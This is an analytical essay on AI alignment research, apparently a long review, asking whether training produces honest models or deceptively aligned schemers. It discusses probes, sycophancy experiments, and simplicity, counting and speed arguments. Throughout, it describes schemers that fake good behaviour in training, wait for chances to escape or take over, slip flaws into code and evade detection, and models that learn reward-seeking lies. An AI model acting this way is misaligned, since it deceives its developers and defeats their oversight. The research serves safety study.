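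This is some of the better evidence for the hope. A probe trained only on easy, truthful answers could have learned to predict the model's output, but it usually didn't. The unsupervised methods did less well. CCS recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, as its designers intended.

Fine-tuning also required these models to keep answering correctly as Alice, which is a reason to expect them to retain the correct answers. A model that learned to give false answers in every context might retain them less well.

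Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that learned false answers from their reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a 3-billion-parameter model read a set of facts and rules and had to say whether a certain conclusion followed. The reward for "it follows" was b even without a valid proof. The reward for "it doesn't follow" was r, but only if the model also gave a complete and correct list of everything that did follow. If the model succeeds at this with probability p, claiming that the conclusion follows pays better when

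b > p · r

Here the model succeeded 77% of the time before training, so with r = 1 the false claim brings more reward on average once b is above 0.77. In seven sets of experiments, which also covered computer code and school mathematics, the model never ended up abandoning honesty when honesty initially brought more reward. It did abandon honesty in most runs where its initial success rate was well below the level needed for honesty to bring more reward. In some runs that started just below that level, the model recovered because practice made its honest answers succeed more often.

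Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to detect whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. In ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer, the same probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, but its scores had shifted. At the original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow. The information was still present, but anyone using the probe to catch false answers would have missed many or most of them. The models still received more reward for valid proofs when the conclusion did follow, which may have helped preserve the distinction.

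Simplicity probably also played a part in these runs. Early in training, rewarding "it follows" where it was true made the model say it more often where it was false, as if training were adjusting one general tendency. In runs slightly above the threshold, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98% as the model learned to distinguish the two cases.

Probes can also supplement a model's own report. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a detector that asks a model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the yes-or-no answer instead of relying on the answer itself. The detector's median score across models was 0.82, where the score is the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest messages, and chance is 0.5. When the question was whether the model had been honest or truthful, the score was 0.79. These results are useful evidence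 that the activations contain information about whether the model lied, but the detector makes too many errors for developers to treat its output as the truth.

### Telling the model who is grading

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to change what the model reports. For scattered errors in human feedback, they accept the optimists' argument that if the feedback is nearly right, the intended behavior may be the simplest fit, and simplicity bias will smooth over the errors. They reject it for systematic errors such as rewarding flattery, because "agree with the user" is also a simple rule that fits much of the feedback. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, then prompts the model in use with a description of a better evaluator than any in training.

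The first experiment fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The test prompts used the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. Another AI model judged whether the answers treated both sides evenly.

| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% |
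| Slanted articles, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels show that extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the improvement. But the correct labels reversed less than half of the decline caused by the slanted training. The judge also came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only directional.

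The second experiment is closer to honest answering. A model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting one earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the label gave a suggestibility of zero.

The rate of false agreement was 21.6% with correct labels, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Overall accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 51.5% without labels. These figures are averages over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

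This gives the hope limited support, since a model can learn from flawed feedback to answer better than most of that feedback required. But whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already received a higher reward, so the zero label continued a pattern from training. The experimenters also knew the correct sums and exactly how the feedback was flawed. And a model that responds to a description of a strict evaluator may be predicting what that evaluator would approve, which is still a form of human simulation and gives the same answers as honesty on one-digit sums. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions on which the model represents something that even the evaluator described in the prompt would miss.

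## Whether a deceptive goal is simpler than an aligned one

In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that a deceptively aligned model is simpler than an aligned one. The optimists' second premise, that the honest or aligned solution is the simplest, would then be false, and a preference for simplicity would make deception more likely.

### Three reasons to behave well

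Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and demanding that no model can do well without fully understanding what its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, the developers would keep moving the coin until "go right" stopped working. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

- An *internally aligned* model has the intended goal written into it.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing that.
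- A *deceptively aligned* model has some other long-term goal, and does what its developers want so that it will be in a position to pursue that goal later.

Hubinger illustrates these with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell.

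The argument from simplicity has five steps:

1. Among models that do equally well in training, training favors those with the shortest descriptions.
2. Each model consists of a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All of them face the same world and the same tasks, so the first two parts are about equally complex in each.
3. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to what they want, but the pointer must pick out the right thing in every training situation.
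4. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, such as getting as many gold coins as possible. Its planning procedure works out that it should behave well for now.
5. So the simplest deceptive model has a shorter description than the simplest aligned one, at least if the developers want something complex.

In symbols,

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(planning procedure) + K(goal)

and only the last term differs. That term grows with the complexity of the intended goal if the model is aligned, but not if it is deceptive.

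Hubinger uses ducklings to explain why a good pointer is complex. A duckling can find its mother with the rule "follow the first thing you see", which is short but fails if a person is there when the egg hatches. Ruling out such cases makes the pointer longer. A deceptive model doesn't need the longer pointer, because once it learns what its developers want, it has a reason to act on that knowledge.

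Someone in the audience objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, since it needs its own goal as well as an understanding of the training process. Hubinger replied that every model needs that understanding, and that a deceptive model works out how to use it each time it runs. The extra reasoning takes computation but doesn't have to make the model's description longer.

### Does the goal come in a separate part?

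Experiments on small networks give some support to the first premise, that training favors short descriptions. Hubinger also cites *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. But another audience member pointed out that the effect disappeared in this example without weight decay. Hubinger leans only slightly toward the view that training finds much the same simple solution whatever route it takes.

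In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that simplicity bias extends to goals. One explanation for the bias is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns predicts better. A model's goal doesn't describe a pattern in the world, so a simpler goal wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. SGD might still prefer simple goals as a side effect of preferring simplicity in general, but that needs separate evidence.

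The second premise treats the goal as a part that could be swapped out without changing the rest of the model. Hubinger calls this picture convenient and doubts that real models will match it exactly. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a design. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information irrelevant to its current one, and networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

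Belrose and Pope also doubt that an objective inside a system must describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many surgical plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the program considered more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital's administrators into calling off all surgery.

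This example shows that a search guided by a score does not necessarily amount to a coherent goal. It is less convincing as a prediction about agents trained on long tasks, which reward planning. But if goals, knowledge and habits are mixed together in a network, the first two terms of Hubinger's formula no longer cancel. For example, Carlsmith notes that reasoning about when to defect might need its own parameters. A schemer could then have a simpler goal but a more complex planner.

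The fourth step also assumes that giving a model a long-term goal is easy. A commenter on Hubinger's talk pointed out that the model would first need to represent the long term and be able to plan that far ahead. Some goals learned in training may also make no sense over longer periods. For instance, "start wrapping up this task" is useful only near the end of a task.

### What it costs to aim at honesty

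The same reader raised a more serious objection to the third step. To do well in training, a deceptive model has to represent what its developers want, and its planner needs a way to refer to that representation. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal. The intended goal may be very complex, but both models already have to represent it in their world models, so its complexity doesn't make the aligned model more complex than the deceptive one.

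Carlsmith develops this point with two calculations. The first estimates how many parameters it takes to represent a concept such as honesty at all. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then the cost per concept is at most

(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters

Even if the simplest deceptive goal took only one parameter, a schemer whose goal left out honesty would save less than a millionth of the model's capacity. Carlsmith thinks the saving is probably even smaller.

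A schemer can't leave honesty out of its world model, because it has to predict what its developers will reward. So the comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to pursue a concept that the model already represents. Carlsmith compares the concept of pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't obvious that a model that already represents both would need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

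Pointers could still differ in length. Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Written in binary, the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. If simple concepts come early in the list, a schemer can point to one of them, while an aligned model has to point to whatever its developers want, wherever that is in the list.

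The second calculation puts a rough limit on this advantage. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, each can have a different 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the pointer to the intended goal is of average length and each bit takes one parameter, the aligned model needs at most about 50 more parameters than the schemer, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion parameters.

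The intended goal might even have a shorter pointer than the average goal. If training strongly favors simple goals and the route it takes has no influence, a schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained to do. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up wanting to maximize the amount of hydrogen. One can avoid this odd prediction by supposing that whatever comes up often in training becomes easier to point to. But what the developers want comes up constantly in training, so the aligned goal would become easier to point to as well.

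Some intended goals may also be simple. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and others have elsewhere described predicting the next word accurately as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger worries less about deception in models trained only to predict text. Hubinger's argument applies mainly to later training, which aims at something like human approval.

### When 50 bits is a lot

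Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. Whether a 50-bit difference is small depends on how simplicity affects training.

Simple goals might help by leaving more parameters for other uses, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference to performance, and random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect.

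The other possibility is that training samples models in proportion to a prior that halves with every extra bit:

P(model) ∝ 2^(−K(model))

The number of parameters in the model then does not affect the odds. If two models do equally well and one has a description 50 bits shorter, that model is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times more likely.

| Extra bits for the aligned model | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds in favor of the schemer |
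|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in a trillion | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 in a trillion | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 in a trillion | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |

Hubinger also describes the problem in bits, saying that developers are some number of bits "underwater". If they are 10 bits short, a modest change such as combining several models might make aligned models more likely. If they are 10,000 bits short, they may have to redesign training completely. Hubinger doesn't claim to know the number. When a reader asked about a factor of two or four, Hubinger answered that this is only one or two bits, and that such a small gap in either direction would be surprising. Carlsmith's 50 bits is much closer to 10 than to 10,000, but it still makes an aligned model extremely unlikely under this prior.

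However, the prior probably exaggerates the effect. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD selects models in proportion to 2^(−K). In small networks, Mingard and colleagues found an upper bound on the probability of a function, with K multiplied by a constant. If that constant were 0.1, a difference of 50 bits would change the bound by a factor of only 32. No one has measured either the constant or the gap in bits for goals in a large model.

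The calculation also assumes that the two models do exactly equally well. If one of them does slightly worse, the crossover formula shows how quickly a 50-bit advantage can disappear. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning made its predictions worse by an average of 0.001 bits per training example. Its simpler goal would then stop paying off after

50 / 0.001 = 50,000 examples

The same arithmetic can favor the schemer. If the reward is flawed and a model loses 0.001 bits per example by staying honest, another 50,000 examples double the schemer's 50-bit lead. So even if training weighs description length against fit in this way, small differences in performance could matter more than the simplicity of the goal.

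### The extra reasoning that deception takes

Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower. An internally aligned model can pursue its goal directly, while a deceptive one first has to work out that pursuing the developers' goal will help it later. A training process that strongly favored fast models might therefore favor aligned ones.

In *Speed arguments*, Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra work into three parts. A schemer has to decide to play along with training. It has to keep checking whether it can now escape or take over. If it also undermines its developers, for example by putting flaws in code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith expects the first task to be fairly easy for an advanced model and the others to be harder. Checking for a chance to escape is like looking for the right moment to start a coup in a country where the police watch everyone, control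 much of the information and regularly set traps.

For the first task alone, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps one after another for each input. If it takes ten steps to decide to play along, and the useful work starts only after that, the decision uses

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the available computation. By the earlier estimate, the schemer's simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith thinks the first effect probably outweighs the second.

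These percentages can't settle the question by themselves, because losing 0.1% of the computation may not hurt a model's performance a thousand times as much as losing 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith offers the estimate as a rough first attempt and lists ways the extra reasoning could add less time. The network might do it in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion in memory instead of working it out every time. But storing it in the parameters would make the network's description longer.

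Hubinger's main reply is that favoring speed is impractical for developers, because fast solutions generalize badly. The evidence is *double descent*, a pattern in which performance on new data first improves as networks get larger, then gets worse, then improves again. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data nearly perfectly did worst on new data. Hubinger thinks strongly favoring speed would lead to these networks. Larger networks can run longer algorithms, so training can find simpler ones, and Hubinger expects developers to keep moving in that direction.

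This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment varied the size of the networks' internal representations, which doesn't necessarily change how many steps the networks can perform in sequence. The smallest network is also the simplest if simplicity means using few parameters, so the result counts just as much against that kind of simplicity as against speed. Carlsmith also reports the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data perfectly, whereas the networks in Hubinger's comparison do.

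Hubinger suggests a milder version that penalizes a model's average running time rather than its maximum. A model that reasons in writing before answering might work this way, since it can stop early on easy questions. Deception would then waste time on easy questions, but it might still be the best strategy on hard ones that already need long reasoning. Reading the written reasoning could also rule out models that scheme openly. Hubinger thinks this would gain developers only about two bits, because a model that hides its scheming is just slightly more complex than one that doesn't.

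Carlsmith suggests, with little confidence, one more possible disadvantage for schemers. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will eventually get money to spend on paperclips. The first may well do better, because he will pick up tastes and habits that help with the work. A model that cares about its task might have a similar advantage over one that has to reason that the task serves another goal.

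### The parody about overfitting

Hubinger also makes the argument by counting models, with essentially one way to be internally aligned, several ways to point to what the developers want, and a huge number of long-term goals that could motivate scheming. Carlsmith calls the general idea the *counting argument*. In its strict form, training will probably select a schemer because there are more of them. Carlsmith gives more weight to the looser claim that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is some reason to rule it out.

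Belrose and Pope reply with a parody argument that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new data, while one that overfits can give almost any answers there, so there are many more ways to overfit.

They work out the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get every training example right is

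19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these functions fail on nearly every new problem, yet the trained network generalized. Larger networks can compute even more of the functions that fail, but they usually generalize better than smaller networks.

Real networks can also learn the bad solutions. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data, and found networks that classified the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Many of these were close to the network produced by ordinary training, which classified 98.5% of new examples correctly.

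According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments err by relying on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability in the absence of a reason to favor some. This rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Like "a random chord", "a random goal" has no single meaning until someone specifies how to pick one.

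### Counting parameter settings

The parody refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. Hubinger replied that the argument for deception never did this. The right things to count are the parameter settings or programs that produce each kind of behavior, and simple functions have more of these. In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained that this makes counting and simplicity equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits unused, and each unused bit can be 0 or 1 without changing the result.

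Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. If the rule for addition takes 200 bits, 800 are left over, so 2⁸⁰⁰ settings implement that rule. If memorizing the training examples takes 600 bits, only 400 are left to determine everything else, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorize them. By this count, networks that generalize far outnumber those that memorize, which contradicts the parody's conclusion that networks should memorize.

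This reply justifies the method but not the conclusion about deception, because the number of settings that produce a schemer now depends on how many bits a schemer needs, which brings back the dispute about pointers. The reply also shows that Carlsmith's 50 bits already allows for the large number of deceptive goals. If the prior gives the intended goal a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, all the other goals together can have a probability of at most 1, so the prior can't favor them by more than a factor of 2⁵⁰. This limit applies whether the advantage comes from one very simple goal or from a huge number of goals as complex as the intended one.

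Counting parameters can even provide evidence against deception. If scheming needs machinery that an aligned model doesn't, each bit used to specify that machinery halves the number of parameter settings that produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope make the related point that deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. They add that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape.

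Byrnes accepts that, other things being equal, counting is evidence against a network being able to deceive or make long-term plans, but replies that anyone who asks what a very powerful AI would want has already assumed that training produced those abilities. This reply works if an aligned model needs the same machinery for its ordinary tasks, as a model that plans long projects probably would. It works less well for anything only a schemer needs, such as checking for chances to escape. The point about gradual change is also uncertain, because a difference that is subtle in the input may be prominent in the model's internal representation.

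Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. In their parody, training should produce a network that overfits and gives the same answer to every new input, because that is simpler than answering correctly. This parody is less successful, because the network would also have to store the training examples as exceptions to its constant answer. With enough examples, storing them takes more bits than storing the correct rule. A schemer doesn't have to store such exceptions, since its planning procedure produces the right behavior in every training situation.

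Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. In 2022, Hubinger put the chance of deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, and at about 70% for language modeling, but warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The failure of the strict counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate but doesn't justify one as low as 0.1%. An estimate that low needs strong evidence that training avoids schemers, which Belrose and Pope only sketch. Developers can also catch overfitting with held-out data, which gave them a way to learn what prevents it, but a good schemer would pass the same test.

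*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between these two, accepting that such arguments are some evidence but giving them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train models. In the comments, the author gives the example of animals with legs. Of all possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. But evolution doesn't choose sequences at random, and legs are common. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up training so that aligned goals are similarly common.

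### Which motives does training reward?

Later work puts less weight on simplicity. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from the effects of a model's behavior. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever parts of a network led to rewarded actions. A motive is *fit* if acting on it in training gives it more influence over the model afterward. A motive is likely if it is fit and also had a good chance of arising in the first place. Simplicity, speed, the number of possible goals and what the model learned in pretraining all affect the chance that a motive arises.

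If reward alone determines what survives, three kinds of motive can be as fit as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want something that they can get only after training, and seek reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests when writing code and pleasing the user in conversation, that together earn the highest reward.

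The motives that developers intend are usually missing from this list. If a coding model can get more reward by passing a faulty test than by following instructions, training favors passing the test. This challenges the assumption Hubinger and Carlsmith both make when comparing goals, that aligned and deceptive models do equally well. When the reward is flawed, schemers and fitness-seekers both have an advantage over an honest model, even if honesty is the simpler goal, so scheming is only one of several possible results.

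Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out aligned models. Developers rarely train a model until its behavior is optimal, and a model may never try a dishonest strategy that would have increased its reward. Current language models behave in many ways as their pretraining would suggest, even after reinforcement learning. Intended motives could also have a good chance of arising because training documents describe them so often. Developers can make training more likely to select these motives by correcting the reward, or by changing the training instructions to permit whatever the reward encourages.

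The familiar arguments from simplicity, counting and speed still matter for choosing among the fit motives, but they favor different ones. Simplicity favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because one general motive may take fewer parameters than a long list of special ones. Counting favors schemers over fitness-seekers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed favors fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers can skip working out why reward is useful, and it may favor kludges over both. A schemer that only seeks reward throughout training might also gradually lose its original goal and become a fitness-seeker.

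Testing before release also changes which models are selected. Developers can, for example, credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose only goal is reward will accept, and the developers will then retrain it or decline to release it. A schemer that aims to be released has a reason to refuse. Such tests can favor honest models, but they can also favor competent schemers if developers can't tell the two apart. But a schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity may reveal that it is scheming.

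Mallen and Shlegeris give no probabilities for these outcomes, and their behavioral selection model describes only part of what shapes an AI system's motives. In a 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen writes that the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's reflection on its own goals, which might be the main influence. Mallen also expects that once AI systems have better memory and can communicate more effectively, they will acquire motives from one another after release, much as people acquire many of theirs from their culture. Neither process necessarily favors the goal that was simplest when training ended.

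## Whether evidence about features carries over to motives

Hubinger opens *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with the example of a network that sorts by color when it could have sorted by shape. He returns to it at the end, guessing that training leads to a deceptive model by default, as it leads to the color rule. The comparison explains well why inductive bias matters, but it is evidence about deception only if a deceptive goal shares the properties that make training favor color.

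### What the two cases share

With both features and motives, two candidates fit all the training data, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns. This matters because, as Mallen writes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the same behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motive behind it.

This part of the analogy holds for any two rules that agree in training, so it doesn't show which one a network will learn. Color had several advantages. Detecting it takes few parameters and very few steps, and a linear readout can find it in an untrained network. The color experiments didn't need to separate these advantages, but a deceptive goal might have only some of them.

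Spurious features and bad habits respond to some of the same treatments. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a method that adds an instruction to misbehave to a model's training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. One test used data in which every review that mentioned food had a rating of 3 or 4, an ordinary spurious feature. Others used data that teaches a model to flatter users or to exploit flaws in its reward. A likely reason the method can help in all these cases is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, so training has less reason to make it the model's default. This links features to dispositions, but flattery and reward exploitation don't require a long-term goal, so the link is only weak evidence about scheming.

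### A deceptive model has to understand the intended goal

A network that learns a shortcut doesn't have to learn the intended rule. In Shah and colleagues' proof, the weights for the complex feature hardly moved from their random starting values. A deceptive model still has to learn what its developers want so that it can act accordingly. Its goal could be simpler than the intended one, but perhaps by only 50 bits, according to Carlsmith's estimate. This difference between shortcuts and deception weakens the inference from one to the other.

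Networks often represent features they don't rely on. A network that recognizes a waterbird but labels the picture by its background somewhat resembles a model that understands honesty but aims at something else, although their outputs depend on different kinds of information. The background largely determines the first network's answer, whereas a deceptive model in training uses its knowledge of the intended goal all the time. If its developers started rewarding something else, its behavior would change accordingly. A shuffling test would therefore show the same reliance on the developers' wishes in a deceptive model as in one whose goal is to do what they want. These two models differ in why they use that information, which the feature experiments don't measure.

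Shortcuts may matter more for how a deceptive goal begins. Besides the argument from simplicity, Hubinger gives one for the case where the route that training takes affects the result. Some evidence for such effects comes from copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data, which sometimes generalized very differently. The argument goes as follows:

1. Early in training, a model picks up proxies that work well enough, such as going right in CoinRun. Refining them brings smaller and smaller gains.
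2. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world. Eventually it understands what its developers want better than its proxies express it.
3. SGD can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. It can also turn a proxy into a long-term goal, which makes the model deceptive.
4. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier, because a pointer that is slightly wrong still costs performance. Once the model is deceptive, its performance no longer depends on which proxy it started with, so training has little reason to correct it.

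Shortcut experiments support step 1 but don't test step 4, because an image classifier that sorts by color does no planning that could make color a goal. Whether the evidence carries over to motives then depends on how easily training can lead a model to pursue a proxy over the long term.

Carlsmith points out a tension between a strong simplicity bias and scheming. Some models would scheme to protect their current goals from further training. But if SGD strongly favors simple goals, it will keep simplifying a model's goal even after the model starts scheming. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, since its goal wouldn't survive anyway. This can't happen with a color rule, which doesn't depend on what the network expects training to do.

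### Shortcuts are cheap to run

Detecting a color takes less computation than recognizing a shape. When a network learns to rely on color, this could reflect a preference for short descriptions, for shallow computation, or for both. Deception takes more computation than pursuing the intended goal, so to the extent that the preference is for shallow computation, shortcut learning is evidence against scheming.

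The evidence about features fits other kinds of misalignment better than it fits scheming. A habit of agreeing with the user is about the closest a disposition comes to the color rule. Among more general motives, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Someone who takes the feature experiments at face value should therefore expect shallow habits and reward-seeking more than scheming.

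It is less clear how strongly training favors computations with fewer steps. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that training penalizes slow reasoning only if the slowness lowers the reward. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every pass whether or not it uses them all, so a few extra steps may carry no penalty when the network has capacity to spare. They matter most when the task itself needs nearly all the available depth.

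### Varied data may not expose a deceiver

Developers can expose the color rule with a red triangle, and moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to change most of what the agent learned. But a successful deceiver behaves as intended in every training situation. Its policy therefore fits the training data as well as the aligned policy does, so under the crossover formula the policy with the shorter description is favored, however much data there is.

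A newer theory suggests that in a tie of this kind, extra data can even strengthen the preference for the simpler policy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealized learner that spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it after each episode. They measure a policy's complexity by its *local learning coefficient*, λ. Near a given solution, the volume of parameter settings whose extra regret is at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Settings that work almost as well are therefore more plentiful around a policy with a small λ. After n episodes, and leaving out smaller terms, the odds in favor of the simpler of two policies are

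odds ≈ n^(Δλ) · e^(−n · ΔG)

where Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG is the simpler policy's extra regret per episode. If ΔG is above zero, the second factor eventually wins and the learner switches to the better policy. If ΔG is zero, only n^(Δλ) remains. With Δλ = 1, the simpler policy is a thousand times more likely after a thousand episodes and a million times more likely after a million. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, by contrast, the odds in a tie stay the same.

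Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a mouse looking for cheese in a small grid. In 60% of episodes the cheese was in a random square, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. Training typically moved through three policies with long plateaus in between. The mouse first went up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the estimated complexity of these policies averaged 28, 126 and 329, respectively. Stopping training on the second plateau would have produced a mouse that sought the corner.

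In this experiment, the intended policy was the most complex one and won because it earned more reward. A deceptive policy that earned as much as the aligned one would not lose this way. It would then matter more which of the two is simpler, though the tie in reward doesn't settle that. The formula favors the simpler policy, so if that is the aligned one, more data would protect it just as well as it would protect a simpler deceptive policy.

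The tie is not complete, either. Developers can stage situations in which a model seems to have a real chance to misbehave, and Hubinger expects this to expose some early deceptive models. But when the developers retrain a model on these examples, it could lose its deceptive goal, or it could keep the goal and become more careful about when to act on it. Hubinger guesses that the second change is smaller. Shah and colleagues' networks did something comparable when they kept the noisy simple feature and apparently memorized many of the examples that this feature misclassified.

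Data might also help by changing which policy is simpler. *Patterning* (2026) proposes measuring how individual training examples affect the complexity of competing policies, such as "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", and giving more weight to the examples that favor the intended one. In principle, this could work even when both policies fit every example. In the *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments, different documents led models to learn different values from identical examples, which is a hopeful sign. Nobody has shown that either approach can make an aligned goal simpler than a deceptive one.

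### Pretrained models already have a concept of honesty

Most of the shortcut experiments started from random parameters, so a complex feature had to compete with simpler ones while the network was still learning to detect it. If a language model can reuse its existing concept of honesty as a goal, as Carlsmith suggests, it has already done most of the learning that put complex features at a disadvantage, which favors the optimists.

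*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives some evidence that a little training may be enough to get models to reveal hidden objectives. The researchers fine-tuned models to admit their mistakes on simple questions, and this honesty carried over to very different situations, including questions about hidden objectives. However, the models got those objectives from their prompts. An objective acquired in training might be harder to bring out, and the method works only if the model can put its objective into words. The researchers say it is still mostly unknown how training data affects the spread of honesty.

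Pretraining also makes the alternatives to honesty easier to learn, because a model that has read about honesty has also read about flattery, fraud and AI systems that deceive people. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where harm would spread even from the activations of a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so pretraining can affect where bad behavior spreads. Pretraining favors honesty only if it makes honesty easier to learn by more than it does the alternatives, and the experiments on photographs and digits can't show whether it does.

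### How researchers choose their examples

Shah and colleagues built their datasets to find out what happens when a simple feature competes with a complex one. Other researchers deliberately made the simple feature the unreliable one. This is a sensible way to study shortcuts, but because the researchers chose these conditions, their results can't show how often the simple rule is wrong outside the laboratory.

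If a network always learns the simplest rule that fits, its failure rate is the share of tasks on which that rule is wrong. The network fails every time if a researcher makes the simplest rule wrong on every task, but with the same bias it fails only 1% of the time on a collection where the simplest rule is wrong for 1% of tasks.

Shortcuts that people find by accident have a similar problem. Doctors and engineers investigate a network when it fails, as with the surgical ink in the skin images. When the simplest rule is the intended one, there is no failure to investigate, and nobody publishes a paper about it. Marty and colleagues, who call simplicity bias "a double-edged sword", are an exception because they built one task in which the reliable rule was more complex than the competing rule and another in which it was simpler. But they chose both tasks, so their work doesn't show how common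 either situation is.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing as people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. But this evidence is also affected by selection. Engineers have learned which data and architectures give good results, and companies keep the systems that work and drop the ones that don't. The usefulness of the systems that remain shows that people can often get the intended behavior when they can check for it, but it is weaker evidence about goals that no test has yet distinguished.

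### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

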